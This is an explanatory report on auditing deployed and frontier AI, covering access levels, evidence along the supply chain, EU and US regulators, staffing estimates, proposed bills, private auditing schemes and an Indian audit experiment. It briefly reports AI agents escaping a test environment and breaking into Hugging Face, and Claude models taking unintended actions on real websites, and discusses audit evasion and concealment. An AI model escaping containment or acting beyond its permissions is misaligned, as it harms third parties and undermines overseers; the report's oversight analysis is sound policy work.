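# Auditing AI across a whole economy: how far state oversight can reach

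## What it means to audit AI that is already in use

An AI audit is a structured check of an AI system, its data or its decisions against a stated standard, by someone other than the team that built it. Auditors have long done similar work on company accounts, food and aircraft, but AI is newer to them. Employers, hospitals, welfare offices and lenders already use AI systems to make or prepare decisions about people, and governments are now taking on some of the auditing. The example of a bank loan shows most of what this involves.

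Suppose a bank screens personal loan applications with a software tool bought from a vendor. The vendor rents the AI model inside the tool from a large AI company. It is a general-purpose model, meaning it can do many tasks and other firms build it into their products. The vendor has added written instructions, a database of lending rules and some extra training on past loans. The tool reads an application and returns a score with a recommendation. A loan officer then approves or declines the loan.

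The case is invented, but the technology is close to available. Lenders have often preferred methods simple enough for their own staff, such as logistic regression, according to *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026). Researchers now also test pretrained models that score borrowers without being trained on the lender's task. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) describes this as a fundamental shift in risk modelling. These models work on tables of figures and are narrower than the one in the example.

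### The model, the training data and the decisions

An auditor at this bank could examine the model. The simplest test is to change only the applicant's sex or postcode in one application and see whether the score is different.

The auditor could also look at the training data. If the vendor used loans from years when the bank turned away people from certain districts, the tool may have learned to do the same. The general-purpose model underneath was trained on a separate, far larger set of data, which the vendor has probably never seen.

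Or the auditor could study what happened to real applicants without examining the technology itself. One common measure is the demographic parity gap, which Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, define as the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. If the tool recommends approval for 62 per cent of men and 51 per cent of women, the gap is 11 percentage points. Whether that breaks a rule depends on the rule, and on whether the men and women who applied had similar incomes and debts. The definition of an audit includes a stated standard because the size of the gap alone isn't enough to judge the tool.

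A deployed AI system is a model together with its instructions, tools, data and surrounding procedures. An audit of the model alone covers one component of that system, and a good result for one deployed system does not carry over to another. Two banks can run the same model and refuse quite different people, because each sets its own cut-off score and has loan officers with their own habits.

### Who holds the evidence

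A developer is an organisation that trains a model or builds an AI system. The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law that sets duties according to risk, uses the word "provider" for roughly the same role. A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work. In the loan case, the AI company that trained the model and the vendor that built the tool are both developers. The bank is the deployer, and the applicant is the affected person.

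These roles can change. A bank that buys an AI system is ordinarily a deployer, as *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (2026) explains, but it may take on the provider's duties if it rebrands the system, modifies it substantially or changes its purpose. The original provider then no longer has those duties but must still cooperate and hand over information, according to the summary in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*. So a bank that used an ordinary office chatbot to review its loan files, instead of buying a system from a vendor for that purpose, would probably become a provider.

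Evidence is scattered along the same chain. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, work through a similar case, in which a financial advice firm's AI assistant starts steering clients toward a fraudulent product, and they sort the parties by what each can reach. Applied to the loan tool, the sorting looks like this:

| Party | What it holds | What it usually lacks |
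|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The model's weights (its learned internal numbers), original training data, test results | The bank's applications and outcomes |
| Vendor | Instructions, lending-rule database, extra training data, tests of the tool | The model's weights and original training data |
| Bank | Applications, scores, officers' decisions, repayment records | The workings of the model, and often the vendor's tests |
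| Applicant | One form and one answer | Everyone else's results |

The chain may have more links than these. Firms often reach a model through a cloud company, as Schnurr (2026) points out in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, a paper for a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft. The vendor then has a contract with the cloud company and may have none with the model's developer. Some tools also call outside services while they run, such as a search engine, whose operator may not know that its results feed into a high-risk decision.

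The AI Act requires suppliers to agree in writing what information and technical access they will give the provider of a high-risk system, but it does not specify how much. Schnurr worries that vague or heavy demands will lead suppliers to withhold their products from high-risk uses. Suppliers would be expected to raise this concern, but they do have real trade secrets to protect, and auditors run into the same secrets.

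Under the Act, an applicant harmed by a high-risk system's output can ask the bank, as the system's deployer, to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The bank must provide that explanation, though it may understand the tool only slightly better than the applicant does. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists credit scoring as a high-risk use and says it is often impossible to find out why an AI system reached a decision.

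### Degrees of access

With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs to a model and read its outputs. White-box access also lets the auditor inspect the model's parameters and internal computations. Some definitions of white-box access include the training data as well, such as the one in *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of the leading AI companies.

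The term "grey-box" is used less consistently. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), it means a limited view of the model's internals, such as the probabilities behind an answer. Dehghantanha and Homayoun use it for a party that has a deployed system's logs, instructions and settings but not the model's weights, as the bank or the vendor does. Two auditors who both report grey-box access may therefore have seen entirely different things.

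Goyal and colleagues divide access into levels instead of using colour labels such as "black box" and "white box". At the lowest level, the auditor sees only the model's final output. The next level is the raw score behind that output, followed by the activations (intermediate numbers) in the model's last internal layer, and so on back to the first layer. They also include two resources that debates about access tend to leave out: how many queries the auditor may put to the model, and how much computing power the auditor has to analyse the replies. An auditor who can see much of the model's internals but is limited to twenty queries may learn little about a bank with a hundred thousand applicants.

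Documents and logs are a separate kind of access, and often the more useful kind for a deployed system. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) lists four records that an institution should be able to produce for a credit-scoring system: model documentation, evaluations of bias and performance, decision logs, and an assessment of the effect on people's fundamental rights. Brundage and colleagues have a much longer list for the companies that train models, which includes system prompts, usage logs, board minutes, approval emails, customer complaints and interviews with staff. An auditor can learn from such records that someone noticed a problem and shipped the product anyway, which querying the system cannot reveal.

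In *Regulatory Monitoring in the Information Economy*, Cohen, Dvoskin and colleagues argue that black-box testing may reveal that a system discriminates, but that finding out how it does so, and how to intervene, requires examining its inner workings. For the most serious cases they propose full reproducibility, where a firm keeps everything needed to repeat the training or regenerate the same outputs. They also note that firms sometimes say that a requested record does not exist. A regulator then needs the power to make the firm create it.

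The AI Act ranks these kinds of access. Under Article 74, authorities get full access to a high-risk system's documentation and the data sets used to develop it, where their task requires it. They get the source code only if they need it to judge compliance and other checks have proved insufficient or been exhausted. The code may not be the most useful evidence for a machine-learning system, since Cohen and colleagues observe that it can distract from the data and training settings that shape what the system does.

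### Audits, certificates, inspections and investigations

Checks before release help decide whether a product should go out at all. The vendor might run the tool on ten thousand old applications and compare its scores with what borrowers later repaid. Checks in use examine what the tool is doing now to this bank's applicants, with this bank's cut-off. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Keeping an eye on AI* (2023) calls the two ex ante and ex post, and places audits and inspections by regulators in the second group. Dehghantanha and Homayoun place auditing before release. In practice people use "audit" for both, so it helps to ask when an "audited" system was audited.

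Certificates and inspections are also easily confused with audits. A certificate is a statement that a product met a standard on some date. It may be based on an audit or only on the maker's own word. Under the EU's CE marking, manufacturers of many products test them against agreed standards and sign the declaration themselves, while riskier products go to a notified body, an accredited outside assessor. In an inspection, officials use legal powers to enter premises, copy records and question staff. They may gather material for an audit, or establish only that the firm keeps the logs it should.

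An incident investigation begins with a known harm and works backwards to the cause, and its findings have to survive a challenge in court or before a regulator. Investigators can also face tight limits on time, scope and access. After autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the only outside inquiry was carried out by three researchers who had six days at OpenAI's offices. Goyal and colleagues report that the inquiry covered seven questions agreed in advance and the researchers could not query the main model involved.

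Firms also audit themselves. A bank's internal audit department did not build the loan tool, so its review fits the definition. But Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) point out in *Can AI be Auditable?* that outsiders seldom see the results of internal audits and do not much trust them. They use the term "external audit" only for work by independent parties.

### Why a passed test does not last

Product safety testing can cover very large numbers of products because copies of a design are alike. A laboratory can test the design instead of every item the factory makes. The mark of the American testing organisation UL goes onto 22 billion products a year, according to Brundage and colleagues.

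The loan tool, by contrast, can behave differently from one test to the next. The AI company may update the model, sometimes without telling anyone, so an auditor who repeats last month's test may be testing something else. The vendor may edit the instructions, or add to the database of lending rules every week. Even if nothing changes, the same application can get two different recommendations, because many models choose their words partly at random. Brundage and colleagues, writing about the most advanced systems, think an accurate audit finding can become misleading in some respects within days or weeks. They want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to expire when those conditions no longer apply.

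Updates can also determine whether legal duties apply. The AI Act's duties for high-risk uses such as credit scoring begin on 2 December 2027, according to the timeline in the European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, applies those duties to a private bank's tool already in service by then only if its design later changes significantly. Someone will have to decide which of the weekly edits, if any, count as significant changes.

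Context also affects how a tool behaves. One that the vendor tested on salaried applicants in one country may do badly with self-employed applicants in another, even if its code has not changed. One general-purpose model may serve thousands of deployers in fields such as lending, recruitment and medicine. A fault in the model can affect all of them at once, and so can a fix, which is why Brundage and colleagues would begin with the model's developer. They accept that this leaves particular uses unexamined, but they also argue that an audit of a firm further down the supply chain is fully credible only if someone has audited the underlying model. The Ada Lovelace Institute noted in 2023 that if the regulators for banks, hospitals and schools each assess the same model, they duplicate one another's work and may make conflicting demands.

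### What a state needs in order to audit

State oversight capacity consists of legal powers, staff, technical skill and access to information. For the loan tool, legal powers let an official demand the decision logs and penalise a refusal. Staff means enough people with time to read the logs, at this bank and at others. Technical skill is the ability to tell a real disparity from noise, or to notice that the vendor tested an older version of the model. Access to information requires first knowing that the tool exists, then getting records in a form that officials can analyse.

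A surplus in one part of oversight capacity does little to make up for a shortage in another. An agency with a hundred lawyers still needs engineers to interpret a model's activations, and three excellent engineers are too few to visit every lender in a country. The US aviation regulator had ample authority over the Boeing 737 MAX, but it delegated so much of the work that Boeing certified 96 per cent of the parts itself, as Brundage and colleagues recount. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

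Several public bodies already have duties of this kind. In the EU, each member state's market surveillance authorities check AI systems already on the market. For banks' high-risk systems, this authority is normally the national financial supervisor. The European Commission's AI Office oversees general-purpose models and, with exceptions, systems whose developer also made the underlying model. The US has no single responsible body. The Federal Trade Commission can order firms to report on their practices, federal supervisors can examine consumer lenders, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation has tested some advanced models before release. New York City and California have their own laws on audits or related assessments. In China, the internet regulator runs the filing procedure, through which developers submit AI services for listing before public release. Rules in force since August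 2023 also provide for security assessments and inspections of generative AI services with significant public influence.

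## The view that a well-funded public regulator can do the job

Governments already send inspectors to aircraft factories, drug plants and nuclear power stations. People who want public regulators to audit AI as well argue that the task is familiar, even though the technology is new. They accept that today's regulators fall short but blame a lack of money, legal powers and access to the companies' models, all of which a legislature can supply. Even the Trump administration, which began by rolling back AI rules, has made the comparison. In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, who directs the White House's National Economic Council, said the administration was studying an order under which the most advanced models would be released only once "proven safe, just like an FDA drug".

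Supporters of this view would assign scarce staff to the few developers whose models everyone else builds on, rather than send officials to every bank, clinic and employer that uses AI. In the bank loan example, they would start with the company that trained the underlying model, although this leaves open how far the findings would apply to the loan tool. There are roughly five "frontier" labs, meaning companies that train the most capable models, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). The institute thinks that with so few companies, the government could assess them faster and more independently than a private assessment industry, which does not yet exist.

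### Who audits in nine other industries

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) tries to work out how much AI auditing a state should do itself and how many people it would need. It compares nine existing regimes. Eight are American and cover the airworthiness of planes, medical software, radio devices, company accounts, credit ratings of securities, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, power grids and defence contractors. The ninth is the EU's regime for large online platforms.

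For each regime they asked who develops the audit's methods, who collects the evidence and who judges it. In aviation, public officials are heavily involved in all three. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the state checks only the auditors.

To explain the differences, the researchers scored each industry on what they call criticality, meaning how uncertain the risks are, how badly outsiders could be hurt, how costly it is to verify a firm's claims, and how sensitive the information is. The measures are crude. For example, they scored uncertainty by the length of the relevant international standards and the share still in draft. They also scored market concentration, the rarity of the skills required, and the public's interest in the industry's risks. Public bodies tended to do more of the auditing where criticality was high and a few firms dominated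 the market.

From this pattern they derived a three-step procedure for deciding who should audit:

1. Judge how critical the audit is. If the possible harm is severe or poorly understood, or the evidence is secret or expensive to check, the auditor should be a public body or someone whom a public body appoints.
2. Ask who has the staff, skills and access, or could build them efficiently. A large volume of audits favours private firms, provided that the work does not require sensitive information.
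3. Choose the type of auditor whose strengths match the answers. Officials are usually more independent, and private firms can usually add staff faster.

Under this procedure, public bodies would run the tests of advanced AI models that need more than black-box access and touch on dangerous matters, such as whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Private auditors under public supervision could handle standard benchmark tests, most security audits and reviews of how a company manages risk. The study therefore supports the case for a public regulator only in the most dangerous part of the work.

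The recommendation also depends on where AI falls on the scale, which the researchers could not settle. They averaged scores for all seven factors, from 1 (low) to 3 (high), and gave company accounting 1.43, aviation 2.43 and nuclear cybersecurity 2.66. Advanced AI got a range from 1.7 to 2.86, so it could be anywhere from slightly more demanding than credit ratings to more demanding than nuclear cybersecurity.

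Stein and colleagues also made an assumption about market concentration, which is usually measured by the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squares of the firms' market shares in per cent. They assumed six AI developers, two with 25 per cent of the market and four with 12.5 per cent, which gives 2 × 625 + 4 × 156.25 = 1,875. Their figure for nuclear power generation is 1,500. If many more companies start training advanced models, the index will fall and the number of audits will rise, and both changes weaken the case for leaving audits to officials.

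### How many inspectors

To estimate staffing, the researchers counted the officials who do audit work in each industry, divided by the industry's revenue, and multiplied by $25 billion, the size of the US generative AI industry in 2024. Aviation has about 1,800 such officials for an industry worth $63 billion, or 29 per billion dollars. At that ratio, an industry of $25 billion would have around 720. The results for the seven regimes they scaled in this way are far apart:

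| Regime | Public staff doing audit work | Scaled to a $25 billion industry |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity of nuclear plants | 40 | 1,250–2,000 |
| Aviation | 1,800 | 600–900 |
| Cybersecurity of power grids | under 30 | 250–400 |
| Medical devices | 1,200 | 100–200 |
| Credit ratings of securities | 30 | under 30 |
| Radio devices | under 30 | under 30 |
| Company accounts | under 30 | under 30 |

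Stein and colleagues concluded that if AI remains critical and concentrated, a jurisdiction such as the US will need hundreds of public auditors. They call their figures initial, rough approximations and note that the number of audits an industry needs does not necessarily track its revenue. Some of the inputs are guesses. The aviation regulator's staff figures do not separate out audit work, so the researchers split its 5,140 flight-standards employees equally among three areas of responsibility and took four-fifths of one share. The nuclear row deserves the least weight because it is scaled up from about 40 people in a market of roughly half a billion dollars.

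They also checked the total by estimating the work that one new model or major update would require within one to three years if the risks proved high. Four kinds of test would each take 10 to 100 people for a month. One is expert red-teaming, in which specialists spend weeks trying to draw dangerous behaviour out of a model. Together, the four tests would take 40 to 400 person-months, so a regulator facing ten such releases a year would need about 30 to 330 people for these tests alone. The range is very wide, but its upper half agrees with "hundreds".

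The study describes who audits in each industry but doesn't measure whether they audit well, so a state that relied on it could copy the staffing of a regime that fails. Aviation, for example, counts as a regime with strong public involvement, and it still failed over the 737 MAX.

The AI industry has grown far beyond $25 billion since 2024. If staffing rose in proportion, an industry ten times as large would need 1,000 to 2,000 auditors at the medical-device ratio and 6,000 to 9,000 at the aviation ratio. The need for auditors probably does not grow in proportion, though, because a developer that sells ten times as much of the same model does not have ten times as many models to test. The number of releases and the range of dangerous abilities matter more. Both have increased, so the estimate of "hundreds" of auditors now looks like a minimum. The study also counted only the auditors needed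 for developers, not those needed for products such as the bank's loan tool.

Even so, the cost is modest by industry standards. If each specialist costs $300,000 a year in pay and overheads, two hundred would cost $60 million a year, about a quarter of one per cent of that original $25 billion. Stein and colleagues suggest covering the cost with a mix of public money and industry fees.

A regulator may find it harder to hire staff than to get funding. More than 70 per cent of staff on US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) audit teams are technical specialists. In 2024 a deep-learning engineer in the US earned $150,000 to $182,000 on average, against $85,000 to $95,000 for a financial accountant, and the leading labs pay their best people far more than the average. The kind of agency also matters. Stein and colleagues reproduce a 2019 comparison of how many lawyers and how many monitors,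 who watch firms routinely, work at US regulators. Monitors made up 98 per cent of the two groups combined at the FDA and 3 per cent at the Federal Trade Commission, which has some of the broadest existing powers over AI companies.

### The AI Office since August 2026

Europe has gone further than anyone else in giving a public regulator the legal powers this view calls for. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, request access to the models and evaluate them (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover. The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the European market and fine a company merely for refusing a request for information (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The rules apply wherever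 the company has its headquarters, so they cover OpenAI and Anthropic.

The office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model developers in the EU, describes them in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. He writes that the office had been very cooperative before August but now expected companies to have checked whether the rules applied to them, drafted their documentation, appointed a representative, and either signed the EU's code of practice or found another way to comply. Developers of models that the Act treats as posing systemic risk got additional questions. The office also opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a channel for firms that build on other companies' models, and it appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing.

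These are early steps, and most of them concern paperwork. A regulator can request documents to confirm that a company has written a risk assessment, but it needs people who can test the model to find out whether the assessment is right.

There are few of those people. Stan put the evaluation unit at 36 staff in July. By late September the AI Office's safety unit had about 40, according to a *New York Times* report summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). The unit is only part of the AI Office, and member states' national authorities have their own duties, but it has much of the technical skill needed to examine the most advanced models. Eight think tanks and dozens of experts have asked the Commission to raise the number to 160 by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), a short report in Czech. Even 160 would fall within the range that Stein and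 colleagues derived from medical devices for the much smaller industry of 2024. In the meantime, AI Founders expects the office to act selectively, mainly on complaints, instead of checking companies systematically.

Some of the criticism comes from the Commission president's own party. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, said after the summer's hacking incidents that the Commission's working methods did not suit such fast-moving developments and that enforcement was "not on the level" he wanted. The *New York Times* report blamed limits on staff and budget, and fears that strict rules would make Europe less competitive.

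This evidence weakens the case for a strong regulator but does not refute it. It fits supporters' diagnosis, since the powers exist and what is missing is mostly people. But it also casts doubt on the claim that politics can supply those people. European governments had two years between the Act's entry into force and the start of these powers, and by then they had a few dozen specialists. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that effective governance of AI agents, systems that act with little human supervision, needs deep expertise and expensive institutions that governments currently struggle to provide. Oueslati was also one of the researchers who produced the 2024 estimate of hundreds.

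### Britain, the United States and the FDA

Britain and the US built their expertise before their legal powers. In 2023 the British government put £100 million into a taskforce that became the AI Security Institute. The institute tests advanced models by agreement with the companies and has no legal right to demand access to them. The US set up its own AI Safety Institute the same year, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Congress allowed it up to $10 million in 2024, a tenth or less of the British founding sum. Neither figure is a current budget.

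CAISI gets unusual access to AI models. Developers give it versions with the safeguards removed, so its staff can see what a model can do when it does not refuse. Its legal footing is weaker. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a draft bill from June 2026, would write CAISI into law and fund it as the government's technical authority on frontier AI, according to the American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*. Under the draft, CAISI would develop voluntary standards.

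The Institute for Security and Technology shows how understaffing can make a legal requirement ineffective. It examined a proposed framework that would require a CAISI evaluation before a model's release. CAISI could not block a model under the framework, and if it missed the deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. An understaffed evaluator would therefore delay a release by a few weeks at most and learn little.

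The FDA is a better test of what a large technical regulator can do. Its centre for medical devices had 1,887 staff in 2018, of whom Stein and colleagues count about 1,200 as doing audit work. By 2025 the agency's public list of AI-enabled devices had passed 1,000 entries. Most of these devices are narrow tools for reading medical images, and most reached the market because the maker showed that the device was substantially equivalent to one already on sale, which often requires no new clinical trial. The FDA's record is therefore good evidence that officials can process many applications for AI products, but weaker evidence that they can examine a general-purpose model in depth or monitor it after release.

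### Putting evaluators inside the companies

By December 2026, three serious bills on frontier AI were before Congress, and none had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. They differ mainly in who does the testing.

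The SAFE AI Act is closest to this view. Its sponsors, two Democrats and a Republican, announced it on 19 November in the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), and it is still a discussion draft. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before release or internal use. Models would have to meet government safety standards. CAISI could also require companies to stay within limits on how fast capabilities grow and to maintain a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues point out that these powers would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

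Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a licensing system under which developers need approval before releasing an advanced model, but it relies on independent verification organisations to do the testing. In September, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) had praised the idea of "truly independent monitors within the AI companies" and called for a law requiring every company to have them. An outside organisation could also supply such monitors, so a monitor inside a company need not be a public official.

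The FRONTIER Act prescribes the least. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced its first version in July with other members of both parties. It would have required large developers to register, report critical safety incidents and undergo an annual independent compliance audit, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). Scott Franklin, a Republican co-sponsor, defended the narrow scope by saying it focused only on a "handful of companies", as quoted in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Trahan has since revised the bill without Obernolte's formal backing. The new version contains no binding federal safety standards and, like MONITOR, leaves testing to independent organisations.

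Resident evaluators have a precedent in the US nuclear regulator, which stations inspectors permanently at power plants. These inspectors see routine work as well as what the operator prepares for a visit. At an AI company, a resident evaluator could read logs as they accumulate, attend the meetings where managers discuss a worrying test result, and examine a model while engineers can still change it. Twenty evaluators at each of five labs would make a hundred people, a manageable number near the bottom of the range that Stein and colleagues suggest. The plan would also address a weakness that Stein and colleagues identify, which is that companies learn the most about their own technology and have little reason to share it. In aviation and medical devices, regulators learned enough from continued access to information to write standard procedures, and private auditors could later take over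 some of the work.

But evaluators who spend years in one company's offices, and may hope to work there, can come to see its problems as the company does. Rotating them between labs would help a little, but would sacrifice some of the knowledge that justified placing them there. Delay is another problem. The SAFE AI Act would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers to halt a model almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take 18 months to begin. Hashim and colleagues call this delay the bill's biggest problem.

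### Learning of incidents from the companies

Critics of public regulation object that regulators still learn what went wrong from the companies they regulate. Even an agency with excellent engineers and the power to impose heavy fines can do nothing about an incident it has not heard of. After the Hugging Face breach in July 2026, OpenAI itself confirmed what its models had done. In October Anthropic reported, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. A police department affected by one of these incidents called a two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026).

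Supporters reply that the law should make reporting compulsory, as it already does for many aviation accidents. California, New York and Illinois have already passed frontier AI laws that deal with incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). A House bill from June, described in PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026), would make developers report dangerous capabilities in their models, which could warn officials before an incident occurs. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would let federal evaluators request companies' internal figures on how much AI development their own systems do, including work that no human reviewed, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides.

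Compulsory reporting would probably have brought both cases to officials sooner, but only if the duty covered them, which it might not have. The EU's AI Act generally exempts testing before a model's release, so the Hugging Face breach fell into what the *New York Times* report called a murky area for enforcement, even though the victim was a real company with customers. Anthropic's incidents also arose in evaluations and internal use. A duty that begins when a product goes on sale would miss the period in which developers run their newest models with the fewest restrictions. The SAFE AI Act's requirement to test before internal use suggests that its drafters noticed this gap.

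Someone also has to act on reports. After the breach, members of the House proposed letting the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). An official with that power would have to judge quickly whether a company's first account of an incident was complete, and whether shutting down the model would do more harm than leaving it running. Companies that fear a shutdown may define incidents narrowly. Penalties for failing to report can discourage this, as can whistleblower channels like the AI Office's, which let an employee contact the regulator without going through the company's lawyers.

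A reporting law cannot make a company disclose an incident it has not noticed. The police department's complaint was partly about slow detection, and a shorter legal deadline would not have shortened that part of the delay. To find such incidents earlier, a regulator would have to require detailed logs and search them without waiting for a report. In Europe, that job would probably fall to the unit of about 40 people.

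## The view that private auditors should do it under public supervision

When Europe's AI Office gained the power to demand access to models, it had a few dozen people able to test them. Supporters of private auditing expected this kind of shortage. Brundage and colleagues think most governments will keep struggling to recruit and retain specialists, and to adapt as fast as the models change. They would have private organisations carry out the audits, while the state sets minimum requirements, accredits the auditors and punishes negligent ones. Financial auditing already works roughly this way. Brundage and colleagues also see a political benefit, because governments will hold a great deal of power over AI in any case and private auditing keeps one function out of their hands.

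Private auditors hire from the same small pool of engineers as regulators, but they can pay more and sell one set of testing tools to clients in many countries. The harder problem is that an auditor who depends on a company for income may not report findings the company dislikes.

### Regulatory markets

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) presents the fullest version of the idea and goes beyond auditing, proposing that governments license private regulators and require firms to hire one. Hadfield and Clark first circulated the plan in 2019. Clark works at Anthropic, which such a regulator would presumably oversee.

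They start from two failings of the present system. Legislatures cannot turn their aims into technical requirements quickly enough, so they hand the details to industry standards bodies. But many of those details are really choices about values, such as how much accuracy a lender should give up to treat groups more equally, and nobody elected the people on the standards committees. The proposal tries to leave the values to governments and the technical work to the market. It has five steps:

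1. The government sets an outcome. It can be a number, such as a maximum rate of fraudulent transactions approved, or a principle, such as no unjustifiable disadvantage to protected groups in hiring.
2. Private regulators apply for licences and have to show that their methods achieve the outcome.
3. Firms must buy oversight from a licensed regulator, but they choose which one.
4. The private regulator sets detailed rules, monitors the firm and penalises violations. It may also build new tools for the purpose.
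5. The government audits the private regulators against the outcome and can revoke the licence of one that falls short.

For the bank's loan tool, the government might require that men and women with similar incomes and debts have nearly the same chance of approval. One private regulator might offer software that samples the bank's decisions every night, while another might send a team to read files each quarter. The bank would pick whichever was cheaper or less disruptive. Hadfield and Clark expect this competition to produce better oversight methods, which they think the public sector is unlikely to develop. A private regulator could also hold licences in several countries, so governments that cannot agree on common rules could still use the same one.

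The bank might also pick whichever regulator was more lenient. Credit-rating agencies show the danger of letting firms choose who assesses them. The US government officially recognises these agencies, but the issuers of securities choose and pay them. Before 2008, the agencies gave top grades to mortgage securities that later collapsed.

Revoking licences prevents this only if the government can see the outcome itself. It could probably do so for the loan tool, by collecting decisions from all banks and comparing them. This would be much harder for a rare disaster, such as a model helping someone build a weapon, because a careless private regulator and a careful one could both go ten years without an incident. Hadfield and Clark accept that regulatory markets will not work in all circumstances. The plan seems better suited to lending, fraud and hiring than to the most dangerous abilities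 of advanced models. New York City already requires independent bias audits of some hiring tools.

### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing*, the January 2026 proposal by Brundage and colleagues, covers only the companies that develop advanced AI models. It also gives auditors a narrower job than Hadfield and Clark do. Auditors would verify a company's claims about safety and security, and judge its practices against its own policies, the law and good industry practice.

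The proposal's main device is a scale of four levels, which tells readers how much an audit can support:

| Level | Time and access | What it can detect | What it can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; black-box access and some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policy and documents | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
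| 2, moderate | Months; grey-box access, internal records, interviews across the company | Sloppy practice; cherry-picked test results | Hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years; white-box access and authority to examine anything | Most concealment and corner-cutting | Compromised monitoring; collusion among several parties | Several million dollars a year |
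| 4, very high | Continuous; checks on computing hardware, unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Evasion methods unknown to the designers | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues call the costs very uncertain, but a level-2 audit would cost a leading AI company very little relative to its revenue. When they wrote, auditors had run only early pilots at level 1. They thought that if investment began soon, level 2 could be ready by mid-2026 and the top two levels in 2027 at the earliest.

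Audits at the higher levels cover the whole company, because an accurate finding about one product can mislead. An auditor might correctly report that a company's public chatbot is well controlled, even though a riskier model runs inside the company with wider permissions.

Companies resist deep access mainly because they fear leaks, especially if a competitor uses the same auditor. The proposal borrows from company mergers, where a "clean team" bound by strict confidentiality reads the other side's secrets and takes no part in decisions that could exploit them. Auditors might work on the company's premises or on monitored laptops. The company should not be able to watch the tests, because it could then prepare its models for them. If it refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw an adverse conclusion, as financial auditors can.

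The rules on independence tighten with each level. At level 1, auditors must disclose conflicts of interest. At level 2, they must also observe cooling-off periods when people move between auditors and AI companies, and they may not depend too heavily on one client. The audited company may still choose and pay its auditor at both of these levels, which are the only ones anyone can currently hope to reach. From level 3, the money must come from someone else.

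### The experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence on that arrangement comes from factories. Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, has required yearly environmental audits of its more polluting plants since the 1990s, and each plant hired and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year experiment, run with the state's pollution regulator, that covered 473 plants and tested an alternative to this system.

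They chose about half of the plants by lot and made several changes there at once. They assigned each plant an auditor at random. A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit. Independent technical staff then went back to a random sample of plants and repeated the auditors' readings. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the repeat checks. The other plants kept the old system.

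Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, but the repeat checks found that 59 per cent did. Suspiciously many of the auditors' readings also fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new rules were 80 per cent less likely to pass a plant that was over the limit. Auditors who worked under both systems also reported more truthfully when the plant was not paying them, so differences in honesty between audit firms do not fully explain the improvement.

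Plants under the new system also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, a modest but clear improvement that came mostly from the worst polluters. Plants had reason to cut pollution because the regulator could impose heavy penalties, up to closing a plant, once it had believable readings.

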